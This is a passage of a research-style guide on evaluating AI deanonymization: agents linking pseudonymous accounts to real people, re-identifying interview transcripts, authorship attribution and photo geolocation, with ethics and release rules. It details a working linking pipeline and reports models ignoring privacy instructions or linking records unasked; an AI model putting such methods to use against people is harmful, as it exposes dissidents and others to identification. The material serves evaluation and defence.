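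The model may also have memorized the answer from its training data. Lermen and colleagues suspect that most training data includes Hacker News and Reddit but not LinkedIn. They point out that their system does better when it reasons for longer, which memorization alone wouldn't explain. This is weak evidence, because a model may need to reason to connect a profile with something it has memorized.

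Wen and Li tested memory directly by switching search off, and three open-weight models still identified between 15% and 28% of the transcripts. They also looked for cases where a model searched for the right name before any result had shown it, since the name then probably came from memory. When they reran those cases without search for two of the models, about 80% of the answers were still correct. Where the name had first appeared in a search result, only 25% and 18% of the two models' answers were still correct without search.

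Memory is a real capability that would also help an agency, but a model that has memorized a filmmaker's career probably has no information about a student who runs a protest account. The tester should report scores with and without search and, where possible, use posts written after the model's training ended. Anyone can download SynthPAI, so its answers may be in newer models' training data.

### The dispute over the Interviewer transcripts

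Several teams have identified real people from interview transcripts that Anthropic published in December 2025. Its AI tool, Anthropic Interviewer, had interviewed 1,250 professionals about their use of AI, and Anthropic had redacted some details from the transcripts. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) found that 24 of the 125 scientists interviewed had mentioned published work, and identified that work for six of them. At least one of the works was a single-author thesis, which gave the scientist's name. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents.

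Li notified Anthropic within a day of the release and proposed taking the data down and asking the participants for consent again. Anthropic replied that the participants had agreed to have their raw transcripts published and knew not to share identifying details if they wanted anonymity. It called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". By 8 January 2026 it had only clarified the dataset's description. Yet the script for the general workforce interviews included an assurance that what people said "won't be personally attributed to you".

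Li's defence is that anyone with a web-searching model could have found the same weakness, and that a public warning helps others release data more safely. Using real transcripts also proved that a company's redaction had failed to protect real people, which invented transcripts could not have done.

The objection is that participants who agreed to publication did not agree to be identified. Some had criticised colleagues, doubted their own skills or described uses of AI that may break their institution's rules, and a stranger can now connect those remarks with a name. The name may also be wrong, in which case the remarks are attributed to someone who never made them. Lermen and colleagues, who ran their own agent on these transcripts, rejected two of its eleven identifications because the transcript contradicted the person's academic profile.

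Lermen and colleagues defend their attack by noting that an earlier paper had already performed a similar one, but this also makes their attack harder to justify as a warning, since the public had already been warned. Wen and Li went through all 1,250 transcripts and found 43 matches that held up over repeated runs. They then built AgentDoxx because, without ground truth, they couldn't tell how reliable such matches were. Li and colleagues used 53 identifiable transcripts to test a better method of anonymization, which could at least protect people in future studies.

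Li's study is fairly easy to defend because it was small and Anthropic heard about it at once, but a test that only measures capability no longer needs these participants. Ko and colleagues' work with the AOL data is harder to defend. They withheld the details of each case, but they identified ten real people who had never agreed to publication. Ethics review doesn't settle whether such studies are defensible. ETH Zurich's review board approved the work of Lermen and colleagues, and the board at Wen and Li's university classed theirs as exempt.

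### A release checklist

Researchers have made different decisions about what to publish. The following rules draw on the more careful ones.

- Data: publish invented people freely, as Yukhymenko and colleagues did. Keep processed profiles of real people private even if every post in them is public, because a compiled set will survive after its subjects delete the originals. Wen and Li withhold both transcripts and answers, and are designing a hosted service on which other researchers could run tests.
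- Code: publish the sampling rules, deletion rules and scoring method so that others can check the result. Withhold the working matching system. Lermen and colleagues kept back their matching code and their web agent's prompts and tool settings, although their appendix prints some prompts for processing Reddit comments. Ko and colleagues released the code for their benchmark of constructed cases, which is easier to justify.
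- Named results: publish no names, and no set of details that would let a reader repeat the search. Lermen and colleagues altered the details in their worked example for this reason. Delete the list of identified people once scoring is finished.
- Notice: tell whoever holds the data before publishing, and include examples they can verify, as Li did. Agree before the test who will inform the people affected. Don't contact anyone on the strength of an unconfirmed match, because the message could reveal one person's interview to another.

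## Testing whether a model can link pseudonymous accounts to people

The details people mention in their writing can reveal who they are. A forum user who mentions a nursing job, two beehives and a slow train to Leeds hasn't given a name, but few people fit all three details. Linking the account to its owner means gathering such details from a large amount of text and finding the one candidate who fits. Researchers could automate this long before language models existed, but only with structured data.

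### The Netflix Prize attack

Netflix published the ratings of 500,000 subscribers, without their names, for a contest to improve film recommendations. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008) showed in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets* that anyone who knew a few of a subscriber's ratings could usually find that subscriber's record and read the rest of it. They used public ratings on the Internet Movie Database to find the Netflix records of known users, and those records revealed the users' apparent political preferences.

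The attack works because the data are sparse. Each subscriber has rated a tiny share of all films, and most have rated a few that hardly anyone else has. The vast majority of records have no similar record in the dataset, so a handful of ratings together is usually enough to identify someone, although no single rating is.

The method scores every record against what the attacker knows, then checks whether the best score stands out. If it doesn't, the method reports no match. That option matters because the dataset covered only about an eighth of Netflix's subscribers, so the person sought was often not in it. Rare items count for more. In the original weighting, where nᵢ is the number of people who share item i:

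Score = sum of 1 / log nᵢ over all the items that both records contain

A film that 50 people rated counts about three times as much toward the match score as one that 100,000 people rated. The attacker's dates can be off by two weeks and some of the ratings can be wrong, because a mistake lowers a record's score without ruling it out.

This method requires a film, a rating and a date in the same form in both datasets. A comment about "that submarine thing my brother made us sit through" contains an opinion of a film, but somebody would have to turn it into a row of data before the method could use it.

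Ko and colleagues gave AI agents the original, structured version of the task, with pools of 1,000 Netflix users. Given eight of a user's ratings, GPT-5 found 99.0% of users and the classical method found 98.8%. Given only two ratings, GPT-5 found 79.2% and Claude 4.5 found 53.3%, with large variation between samples. The paper compares GPT-5's 79.2% with 56.0% for the classical method, but that version tolerates date errors of only 14 days, and the test shifted dates by up to 21. A version that tolerates 21 days found 60.2%, which is a fairer comparison. GPT-5 therefore has an advantage on structured data, but only in the hardest cases. A bigger change is that the agent worked from plain-language instructions, while the 2008 attack needed experts to design a scoring rule.

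### Four stages for ordinary text

Lermen and colleagues built a system that starts from raw posts. It takes two collections of text, such as LinkedIn profiles and forum accounts, and looks for pairs that belong to the same person. They call its stages extract, search, reason and calibrate.

In the extract stage, a model reads everything in an account and writes a short summary of its owner. For the split Reddit histories, two models reduced hundreds of comments to a short list of traits. The first discarded comments that revealed nothing about the writer, and the second listed traits that were both unusual and likely to last, such as a city, a profession or a rare hobby. Extraction fails when people reveal little. It also fails occasionally because the model refuses, as it did for 83 Reddit users because of inappropriate content in their comments. The later stages cannot use anything the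 summary omits, including most of the writing style.

The search stage turns each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. It then returns the candidates nearest to the query, the account or profile the system is trying to match. This takes little enough compute to run against tens of thousands of accounts, but two strangers with the same job in the same city also end up close together. In the split Reddit histories, the true match came first for only about 60% of queries and was among the nearest 15 for about 80%. The next stage received only those 15, so the system could not identify more than about 80% of people, however good its reasoning. Closeness is also weak evidence that a match exists. When the researchers ranked queries by how close their nearest candidate was, those with a true match ranked barely higher than those without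 one.

A language model then reasons about the shortlist and picks the most likely candidate. In the Hacker News experiment, it could also reject every candidate, and a stronger model checked its choice. Two comments about the same actor in the same film have similar embeddings even if one praises him and the other says he ruined it, but a reasoning model can count the disagreement against a match. The model can't identify someone the search missed, and it may pick a stranger who happens to fit.

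Calibration ranks the proposed matches by confidence so that the attacker can keep only the surest. The simplest way is to use the checking model's own confidence score. For the split histories, Lermen and colleagues ran a tournament instead, in which a model repeatedly compared two proposed matches and judged which was more plausible. A standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, converts the results into a rating r for each match:

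Probability that match i beats match j = exp(rᵢ) / (exp(rᵢ) + exp(rⱼ))

Fifteen rounds of the tournament took about 37,500 comparisons, while comparing every pair would have taken about 12 million. A tournament needs a large batch of queries, so it doesn't help someone looking for a single person. It also needs a good judge. On the Reddit film forums, the tournament cut recall at 90% precision from 8.7% to 3.6%, perhaps because the judge was a smaller model than the one whose confidence scores it replaced.

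### How much each stage adds

In the Hacker News experiment, the system searched about 89,000 Hacker News accounts for the person behind each of 987 LinkedIn profiles. In the split-history experiment, it compared the older halves of 5,000 Reddit users' comments with a pool of 10,000 newer halves. Every query had a correct match to find. The table gives recall at two levels of precision.

| Method | Hacker News, 90% precision | Hacker News, 99% precision | Split Reddit histories, 90% precision | Split Reddit histories, 99% precision |
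|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Search | 26.3% | 4.4% | 38.3% | 16.0% |
| Search and reasoning | 54.2% | 45.1% | 47.8% | 20.3% |
| Search, reasoning and tournament | not run | not run | 67.3% | 38.4% |

The classical figures exaggerate the contrast with language models. Lermen and colleagues adapted the 2008 Netflix method themselves. For Hacker News, they used 332 attributes, such as employers, cities and programming languages, but for the Reddit histories they used only the list of communities each person had posted in. On Hacker News, the method ranked the right account first for 5.1% of profiles, but its scores couldn't separate correct matches from mistakes. The near-zero results show that the method is poorly suited to forum posts. A better system without language models might have done much better.

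On Hacker News, the reasoning stage helped most at 99% precision. A search by meaning ranks some wrong candidates very near the top, and a few of these are enough to force a higher cutoff that excludes hundreds of correct matches. Letting the model reason for longer helped only at the strictest setting, where it raised recall from 36.0% to 45.1%.

The 45.1% figure could change a great deal with one or two more high-confidence errors, because it represents about 445 correct matches and 99% precision allows only four wrong ones alongside them. In the paper's experiment on pool size, recall for the same pool and precision was 33.0%. The published confidence interval, 42% to 48%, doesn't cover this uncertainty because it treats the cutoff as fixed. Testers who report recall at 99% precision should also report how many errors determined the cutoff.

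Reddit film users were far harder to match, since the system saw only their opinions of films and nothing about their jobs or towns. Recall was 8.5% at 90% precision and 2.8% at 99%. It depended heavily on how many films a person had discussed in both halves of the data:

| Films in both halves | Users | Recall at 90% precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,729 | 3.1% |
| 2–4 | 3,693 | 8.4% |
| 5–9 | 1,118 | 23.2% |
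| 10 or more | 241 | 48.1% |

The overall figure of 8.5% mostly reflects how many people in the sample had written very little. A different mix of users on the same forums would have produced a different average, so a tester should publish the results broken down by how much people had written.

### Larger pools and rarer matches

Lermen and colleagues measured recall on split histories with pools of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 accounts. A national agency would search far more than that. They fitted a straight line to these results and extended it to a million accounts, which gives an estimate of about 35% recall at 90% precision. They warn that this estimate has large margins of error.

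The warning is justified, because the line is fitted to three points and extended to a pool a hundred times larger than any tested. Predicted recall falls by about 16 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the pool, compared with nine on Hacker News, so the rate of decline depends on the data. If the line were extended further, it would reach zero somewhere above 100 million accounts, where predicted recall on Hacker News would still be more than 20%.

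The finding that about 9% of matchable users remain identifiable when only one query in 10,000 has a match comes from the search and reasoning stages alone. The calculation can't include the tournament, which makes each result depend on the other queries. The test's 5,000 unmatched accounts are too few to establish the 9% figure, but it suggests that some people are so distinctive that their true matches outrank every false one in the test.

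### Agents that search the open web

In some tests, the agent receives an account with the direct identifiers removed and searches the web for its owner, without a pool of candidates. Lermen and colleagues' agent correctly identified 226 of 338 Hacker News users, or 67%, at 90% precision. It did worse on Reddit, where it identified 13 of 25 academics and 9 of 36 people from a software careers forum. Many posts on the careers forum were about generic software topics and mentioned no employer or project.

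Wen and Li tested newer models on their 822 partly invented interviews. The best five of fifteen configurations each identified between 47% and 48% of the speakers. Models could propose several names for one interview, so most of their raw suggestions were wrong. Keeping only the names that a model marked as high or very high confidence raised precision for the six strongest configurations with web search from 18–45% to 89–97%. An attacker can apply this filter with almost no extra effort, but has to check how well it works for each model. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right in 97% of its "very high" answers but only 44% of its "high" ones.

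Finding the right page was harder than recognising the person on it. When the speaker's name appeared in the search results, the models identified the speaker correctly 91% of the time, but even the best configuration found the name for only 53% of interviews. More reasoning helped partly by improving the searches. For GPT-5 Mini, it raised the share of interviews in which the name appeared from 27% to 43%, and accuracy from 25% to 39%. An agency that could search tax or employment records as well as the web might therefore do better with the same model. When the models failed to identify a speaker whose name was in the results, they usually named another real person.

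These results are stronger evidence than the identifications of participants in Anthropic's published interviews. In 24 attempts, Li's agent made seven matches with very high confidence. Li read the transcripts and publications and rejected one match because the project seemed to be still under review, leaving six. Lermen and colleagues later identified nine of 33. The similar proportions, 25% and 27%, don't establish a successful replication because the two teams started from different selections of the same 125 scientists. As shares of all 125, the results are about 5% and 7%. Ko and colleagues also identified six scientists but can't tell whether they are the same six Li identified.

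Only the participants and perhaps Anthropic know who gave the interviews, and none of these papers reports that either has confirmed a match. The person who checks a match sees the same transcript and publication that the model used to make it. A colleague on the same project might pass that check just as well, and a publication with five authors leaves five candidates. Recall is also unknown, because nobody knows how many of the scientists could be identified.

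Repeating the search removes some of the doubt about whether a match is correct. Wen and Li reran the search on 72 interviews for which an agent had named somebody, and accepted a name only if it came up in at least three of four runs, with high confidence in two of them. Forty-two of the 72 met this standard. Many names from a single run therefore don't recur reliably, and those that do can still be wrong, because a model can make the same mistake four times.

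Independent researchers have done less to check how well models match one large database against another. The later studies tested agents on interviews, search histories or structured records, and Lermen and colleagues withheld the code and data that another team would need to rerun their experiments exactly. Several teams have published results that support the general finding that current models can identify many people who leave public traces, but the recall figures for pools of 10,000 or 89,000 accounts come from a single team.

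### Rewriting text to prevent identification

Someone who is about to publish interviews or chat logs can first rewrite them to make the speakers harder to identify. Li and colleagues compared several ways to do this on 53 real interviews whose speakers an agent had already identified. Three models then tried to re-identify the speakers from each rewritten version. Li and colleagues also measured how much information useful for research survived, by counting links between facts about a speaker's background and what the speaker said.

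| Method | Interviews still identified, out of 53 | Information kept |
|---|---|---|
| Masking names, dates and similar items | 26–40 | 96% |
| One rewrite with detailed instructions | 23–33 | 97% |
| One rewrite with minimal instructions | 11–18 | 87% |
| An earlier anonymiser that uses a language model | 10–12 | 66% |
| AURA, adapted to each interview | 0–7 | 72–76% |
| Random word replacement, strongest setting | 0 | 0% |

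AURA, the researchers' own method, begins with an agent that searches the web to find which passages might identify the speaker. A model masks those passages and writes several sets of replacements, and the system picks the set that reveals the least. The choice of what to mask seems to matter most. When AURA used a fixed list of eight attributes, such as age and occupation, between 3 and 14 interviews remained identifiable. Detailed instructions about what to change and what to preserve worked less well than minimal ones, presumably because the model preserved identifying details along with the useful ones.

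Wen and Li tested defences on 143 interviews in which at least one of twelve model configurations had identified the speaker. Masking names and similar items reduced average accuracy from 75% to 62%, and paraphrasing the masked text reduced it to 46%. Replacing true details with plausible false ones reduced it to 34%. Some models detected that the false details contradicted the rest of the interview, treated them as transcription errors and still identified the right person.

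An average understates the risk because an attacker can try several models. At least one configuration still identified 85% of the speakers after masking and 69% with false details.

Instructing the model to protect privacy, without changing the text, reduced average accuracy further, to 22%. But Gemini 3.1 Pro, which named nobody correctly under this instruction, had still found the speaker's name in its search results for 62% of interviews. Llama 4 Maverick ignored the instruction, and its accuracy rose slightly. An attacker who controls the model's instructions would leave this one out.

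A privacy instruction could prevent a model from identifying people by accident. Ko and colleagues gave models two small tables with one person in common and asked for an ordinary analysis, such as whether customers who write reviews spend more. Claude 4.5 linked the person's two records in 77% of cases without being asked, but in only 7% when given a privacy instruction. Each table had only ten records, so the test shows that unrequested linking happens but not how often it would happen in a large database.

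Rewriting protects only text that nobody else has seen yet, not posts that a data broker has already copied or messages that an agency has intercepted.

### People who hide

None of these tests includes anyone who was trying to avoid identification. The results for people who revealed little suggest that a careful person would be much harder to find. Recall was 3% for film users with one film in common, and agents identified only a quarter of the people from the careers forum.

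The AURA results come closest to testing how well careful hiding works. All 53 speakers were identifiable before the rewriting, and at most seven were afterwards. But AURA could check a whole interview for weaknesses before anyone else read it. A person with a pseudonymous account writes one post at a time for years and may forget mentioning a sister's wedding in the first post. The extract stage can process all the posts together, so hiding becomes harder the longer the account is active.

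How much a person must conceal to stay anonymous also depends on how far the searcher has already narrowed the list of candidates. Suppose an account reveals two independent details that each fit one person in eight, so together they fit one in 64. In a pool of 89,000 people, that leaves about 1,400 candidates, but in a students' union of 40 it probably leaves only the account's owner. A protest organiser might therefore be safe from a nationwide search but easy to find for police who already suspect the union.

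Lying about personal details can help a pseudonymous user avoid being identified, but it may put someone else at risk. If an organiser in one city claims to be a dentist in another, a system may find a real dentist there and name that person with high confidence. Testers should therefore record how often the system fails and whom it names when it does.

A tester could take accounts with known owners and remove clues a few at a time. This would approximate how people hide their identities, without involving anyone who is in danger. The film experiment comes close to this because it reports recall by the number of films in common. A fuller test would plot recall against the number of remaining clues, separately for pools of forty, several thousand and a million candidates.

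Testers would have to repeat linking tests with each new generation of models, because old posts stay available. On the 143 interviews in Wen and Li's test of defences, GPT-4.1 Mini, released in April 2025, identified 42% of the speakers before any rewriting. GPT-5.6 Terra, released in July 2026, identified 95% from the same text. The gap overstates a year's progress, because the models are of different classes and the sample contains only speakers whom some configuration had identified. Still, a person who wrote carefully enough to escape identification by the models of 2025 can't rely on the same posts to protect them now.

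## Testing authorship attribution from writing style

A protest organiser who never mentions a job, a town or a friend may still be recognisable from their writing style. One person writes "since" where another writes "because", and some people put a comma before every "and". Agarwal, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Genre Authorship Attribution via LLM-Based Retrieve-and-Rerank*, date this kind of analysis to 1440, when Lorenzo Valla used it to prove that the Donation of Constantine, a decree supposedly granting power to the popes, was a forgery. It also helped solve the Unabomber case. But people also tend to keep writing about the same subjects, so a careless test measures how well a system matches subjects instead of style.

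### Attribution, verification and search

Suppose police find an anonymous leaflet calling for the march. If they have writing by all forty members of the students' union, they can ask which member wrote the leaflet. This is attribution among known authors. If they have only one suspect, they can ask whether the leaflet and the suspect's essays have the same author, which is verification. If they have no suspects, they can search tens of thousands of accounts for the most similar writing.

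For attribution, researchers usually report the share of correct answers. For verification, they often report F1, which combines precision and recall into a number between 0 and 1, or the equal error rate. The equal error rate is the error rate when the system is set to wrongly accept different-author pairs at the same rate as it wrongly rejects same-author pairs. For search, they report how often the right author appears in a shortlist.

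A model can score well on verification and still be a poor search tool. *AuthBench* (Huang, Zhang and Cardie, 2026) tested 47 neural models on texts in ten languages. The best verifier, a small Llama model, had an equal error rate of 7.6%. At that rate, comparing one leaflet with all 21,808 texts in the test's candidate pool would produce about 1,650 false matches. Even the 7.6% figure makes the model look better than it is, because the test compares every text with every candidate. Judging by the dataset's mix of languages, nearly nine in ten of those pairs are in two different languages and so are easy to reject. In the search test, the best model put a text by the right author in its top five for 26% of queries. That model was a poor verifier, with an equal error rate of 15.7%, so testers should measure the task that the user would perform.

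### Turning a text into numbers

Older methods count features of a text. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) uses twelve, including average sentence length, the number of punctuation marks, the variety of parts of speech and the number of function words such as "the" and "is". Function words are useful because writers need them on any subject. Other systems count thousands of features.

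An invented example with three features shows how the comparison works. The "spread" column is the standard deviation, which measures how much writers typically differ from the average.

| Feature | Average writer | Spread | Leaflet | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Since" as a share of "since" and "because" | 30% | 10 points | 50% | 45% | 20% |
| Commas per 100 words | 5 | 1 | 4 | 4.5 | 4 |
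| Words per sentence | 18 | 4 | 22 | 24 | 22 |

Subtracting the average and dividing by the spread puts the features on the same scale. The leaflet becomes the vector (2, −1, 1), Anna's writing becomes (1.5, −0.5, 1.5) and Ben's becomes (−1, −1, 1). A common way to compare two vectors is cosine similarity, which runs from −1 to 1:

Similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The leaflet's similarity to Anna's writing is 5 / (2.45 × 2.18), or 0.94. Its similarity to Ben's is zero. Ben's writing matches the leaflet exactly on commas and sentence length, but "since" is unusually rare in his writing and unusually common in the leaflet.

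Newer systems learn which features of writing to compare. Agarwal and colleagues trained a language model on two documents by each of 197,559 authors, so that its embeddings place texts by the same author close together and texts by different authors far apart. The trained system can compare texts by authors who were not in the training data. A slower model then processes the query text together with each of the 100 closest candidates and reorders the candidates.

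Other methods use a language model's ability to predict text. *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models* (Stropkay, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained a separate small model on each of eight authors' books, and each model predicted new text by its own author better than new text by the others. This requires far more writing than most suspects have produced. *One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification* (Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues, 2025) avoids that requirement by using an existing model's word probabilities to measure how well one text's style carries over to another. With a large enough model, this method mostly equals or beats systems trained on text labelled by author.

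### From 100,000 blogs to PAN

In *On the feasibility of internet-scale author identification* (2012), Narayanan, Paskov and colleagues showed that writing style could narrow down a very large pool of candidates. They took three posts from a blog and searched for the rest of that blog among 100,000 others. The right blog came first about 20% of the time and was in the top 20 about 35% of the time. When the system answered only if it was confident, precision rose to over 80% with what the paper calls 50% recall, meaning half of the 20% it could get right by always guessing. The system therefore identified 10% of the authors overall, as a passage quoted in Slashdot's *Anonymous Cowards, Deanonymized* (2012) explains.

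Much of the later work on verification has used PAN, a series of competitions in which teams run their systems on the same data. Lermen and colleagues describe its datasets as having around 100 authors. That fits the 2022 and 2023 editions, which had 112 authors each, but Huang and colleagues list about 278,000 for the 2021 edition, which used fan fiction. The smaller editions were harder in another way, because systems had to compare different kinds of text, including writing with speech.

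### Mistaking topic for style

In the 2012 blog experiment, as in many authorship tests, a system can match posts by topic instead of writing style. If it links posts from a beekeeping blog because they all mention bees, that is poor evidence that it could connect the beekeeper to a political leaflet. Narayanan's post *Is Writing Style Sufficient to Deanonymize Material Posted Online?* (2012) argues that researchers must test across contexts to avoid this problem. His team searched 3.5 million Google profiles for people who listed more than one blog, which produced about 2,000 pairs.

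One remedy is to pair texts by the same author that cover different topics. Kiefer, Balthes and colleagues did this for a German benchmark in *When Writing Style Drifts* (2026), taking the two texts in each pair from different forum threads, reviews of different stories or different works of fan fiction. Even then, *Addressing Topic Leakage in Cross-Topic Evaluation for Authorship Verification* (2024) points out that supposedly new topics may resemble those in the training data, which inflates scores and makes the ranking of systems unstable.

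A stricter remedy is to change the genre too. The best-known data for this comes from HIATUS, a programme run by IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research arm. It launched in September 2022 and was planned to run for 45 months. According to IARPA's *HIATUS* page, the programme funds both systems that identify authors and systems that conceal authors' identities, and evaluates them against each other on multilingual documents that the teams can't see in advance. Its stated uses include tracing malicious information campaigns, finding counterintelligence risks and protecting writers whose work could put them in danger.

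Few people publish in several genres under one name, so IARPA had writers produce texts in more than one genre. In one example, the query text explains how to make a curtain tie-back, and the same author's other text reports on an earthquake. The candidate pool also contains rug-making instructions and an article about war reporting, written by two other people. A system that matches texts by topic will choose one of those two instead of the earthquake report.

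Agarwal and colleagues ran two ordinary search methods on this data, one that matches keywords and one that matches meaning. Neither put the right author in its top eight for even 1% of queries. Their system did so for 48% of queries on long documents and 68% on shorter ones, compared with 26% and 34% for the previous best. Testers should always include a content-only method like the two search methods, because if it scores well, the test may be measuring topic rather than style.

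The HIATUS figures may still be somewhat too high. IARPA commissioned the queries and their correct matches, while most of the wrong candidates came from websites. If commissioned writing is recognisably different from website text, systems are in effect choosing from a much smaller pool.

A system can also learn the opposite mistake of preferring texts on different subjects. This happened when Agarwal and colleagues trained the reordering model only on wrong candidates that resembled the query. Reordering then lowered the share of long-document queries with a correct match in the top eight from 42% to 35%. A good test therefore needs same-author and different-author pairs, both on similar and on different subjects.

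How far scores fall across genres depends heavily on the method. On CrossNews, a set of English news articles and tweets, a Llama model given only instructions had an F1 of 0.77 on pairs of articles and 0.79 on pairs of tweets, but 0.40 when it compared an article with a tweet. Kiefer and colleagues trained versions of a newer model, Gemma, for the task. The best scored 0.90 on pairs of tweets and 0.87 on mixed pairs. A large fall may therefore mean the system needs better training, and doesn't prove that a person's style disappears when they change genre.

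### Language models as attributors

The table compares recent results. The scores use different measures, so they are not a ranking.

| Source | Task | Text | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Zhang | Spot one target's articles in a set where half are the target's | English news | F1 of 0.65 |
| Kiefer and colleagues | Verify pairs within one genre | German, at least 50 words | F1 of 0.78–0.89 |
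| Agarwal and colleagues | Search about 7,400 documents across genres | English, median 206 words | 68% in top eight |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Search 31,000–34,000 documents across genres | English, median 581 words | 48% in top eight |
| Huang and colleagues | Search 21,808 documents | Ten languages, mostly under 500 tokens | 26% in top five |

Language models can often identify an author from very little writing when there are few candidates. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025), a review, describes a method that picked the right author of film reviews or blogs from ten candidates about 85% of the time, using one sample from each. The film reviews and blogs may have the same topic problem as the 2012 experiment. The paper also covers a study of computer code in which a model compared small groups of candidates in a tournament and identified the right author among hundreds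 about two-thirds of the time.

A model can't identify a text's author without writing samples to compare it with. *Author Representation Strategies for Zero-Shot Authorship Attribution* (2026) gave models only anonymous labels for the candidates. The best model was right 43.3% of the time with three candidates and 8.0% with fifteen, while random guessing would give 33.3% and 6.7%. With ten texts per author, the model got only three more right than expected from chance with three candidates and two more with fifteen. This setting is a useful control because a much higher score would suggest that the test was leaking the answers.

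Zhang and Zhang's agent was much more accurate when it could search a prepared database of journalists' articles. When GPT-4.1 suggested 20 possible authors of a news article from its own knowledge and a web search, the list included the right one 1.2% of the time. With the database, that rose to 78.1%. However, the database search used keywords and similarity of meaning, and many journalists cover one subject, so much of this improvement probably came from topic rather than writing style.

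These experiments probably understate what the strongest current models could do. Agarwal and colleagues found that larger models did better, but the largest they could train had 12 billion parameters. HIATUS also prohibits the use of its data in closed models such as GPT, so outside testers can't run the best cross-genre test on most frontier models. Because every HIATUS query has a match, the results don't show how often a system would wrongly name someone when the real author is missing from the pool.

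### Short, old and foreign-language texts

Style is hard to measure in a short text. If "since" and "because" together appear three times per thousand words, about 86% of 50-word posts will contain neither. Huang and colleagues grouped their results by length in tokens, the words and word fragments that models process.

| Length in tokens | Right author in top five | Equal error rate |
|---|---|---|
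| 1–10 | 19% | 10.4% |
| 11–100 | 22% | 7.8% |
| 101–500 | 44% | 6.0% |
| Over 500 | 54% | 4.8% |

Surprisingly, a system can find the right author from ten tokens almost a fifth of the time. A simple comparison of short strings of letters did nearly as well, at 16%, so repeated phrases or subjects may explain much of this accuracy. Short texts matter less when an account has hundreds of posts, because an analyst can combine them. Testers should therefore report results for single messages and whole accounts separately.

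Texts written years apart are also harder to match. In the German benchmark, F1 for reviews fell from 0.90 when the author wrote the two reviews within a year to 0.69 when they were nine or ten years apart. For forum posts, it fell from 0.76 to 0.68.

There is much less evidence for languages other than English. *Trends and Challenges in Authorship Analysis* (2025) counted 59 studies, of which 25 covered only English and no more than four covered only any other given language. In AuthBench, the best model for each language put the right author in its top five for 42% of Chinese texts, 27% of English ones and 19% of Russian ones. The texts in each language came from different sources and genres, so the higher Chinese score doesn't show that Chinese writers are easier to identify. There is also a gap in the evidence on people who write in two languages. *Leveraging Multilingual Training for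 Authorship Representation* (2025) trained a system on many languages but did not test whether it could match one person's writing across two of them.

### Disguise and machine-written text

A language model can rewrite a leaflet in a different style in seconds. Zhang and Zhang's agent first identifies the features that reveal the author, then uses them as instructions for the rewrite. Zhang and Zhang report that this makes authors harder to identify while preserving the meaning. *Unraveling Interwoven Roles of Large Language Models in Authorship Privacy* (2025) found that disguising the style was generally more effective than a model's attempts to imitate the original, but that repeated imitation restored part of the original style. Tests should therefore include an opponent who knows about the rewriting and tries to undo it.

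Average results can also mislead someone deciding whether to rely on rewriting to disguise their style. Shokri (2025) objects in *Personalized Author Obfuscation with Large Language Models* that most studies report only broad averages, which don't show how well rewriting works for individual users. Testers should report how many people remain identifiable after rewriting and what their writing has in common. Someone could also write a threat in an organiser's style, so testers should include such forgeries and count how often a system attributes them to the person imitated.

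Text drafted by an AI may contain little of the user's style. *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) reports that language models still struggle to imitate how ordinary people write. Two strangers who use the same chatbot might therefore look like one author. Kiefer and colleagues cite earlier work in which AI assistance made authors' writing more alike and could increase false positives. They found no sign in their own data that texts from 2023 to 2025 were harder to verify than older ones, but they didn't know which texts involved AI. A better experiment would have the same people write once alone, once with AI editing, and once from an AI draft.

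People can also use software to try to identify which model wrote a text. *Authorship Attribution in Multilingual Machine-Generated Texts* (2025) tested this with seven models and human writers in 18 languages, and some methods worked much better than others. Even if the software identifies the model correctly, any user of that model could be the author.

### When style helps

Lermen and colleagues matched accounts mainly by content and left combining it with style to future work. The error rates suggest that adding style would help once content has narrowed the search to a few people. Suppose a style verifier is wrong 22% of the time, both when two texts share an author and when they don't, which is roughly the level of the German forum results. Such a verifier is far too inaccurate for searching a large pool. But if the facts in an account have already narrowed the field to five equally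 likely people, and the verifier accepts exactly one of them, the probability that this person is the author rises from 20% to about 76%, assuming its errors are independent.

Writing style therefore helps most when the content of a text has narrowed the candidates to a few, such as five co-authors of a publication, or when the text contains almost no personal facts but the police already have a small group in mind. In both cases the analyst needs writing samples from each candidate, which a university or employer may be able to supply.

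The 76% figure is probably too high for people who work together. Five members of a union committee may share slogans, edit each other's leaflets and copy the same phrases, so a verifier that wrongly accepts one of them is more likely to wrongly accept the others. A test for this use should draw its wrong candidates from the author's colleagues rather than from strangers, as most benchmarks do.

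## Testing photo geolocation

An account in the invented case posted a picture of banners drying in a courtyard, and the police want the address. A vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, can try to work out the address from the picture alone. Current models usually name the right country and often the right city. They find the right building far less often, so a test has to measure errors in metres as well as kilometres.

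### How a model finds a place

*Evaluation of Geolocation Capabilities of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhang and Cheng, 2025) describes how Gemini 2.5 Pro located a picture taken in Jakarta. The words on two signs suggested Indonesia or Malaysia. The name "Gambir" and a railway company's initials narrowed the location to one station, and a monument in the distance was consistent with that location. The model then compared the scene with maps and street-level imagery to get coordinates.

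Tools help at each step. Zooming in can make a sign legible, and a web search can show which town has a particular combination of shops. Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Not Where You Think*, built a system that first lists the clues in a picture and then searches from country down to street, checking each guess online. When they only asked GPT-5-mini for the location, it placed 7.6% of pictures within 1 km. Web search raised this to 11.0%, and the full procedure to 17.0%. A tester who only asks for the location could therefore underestimate by more than half how many pictures the model can place within 1 km.

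The clues that identify a street differ from those that identify a region. Among pictures that Gemini 3 Flash placed within 1 km, signs came up in its reasoning for 69% and small street fixtures for 66%. Among those it placed only roughly, vegetation and climate each came up for 75%. But Shi and colleagues left out the pictures the model got wrong, so signs may come up just as often in its reasoning about those.

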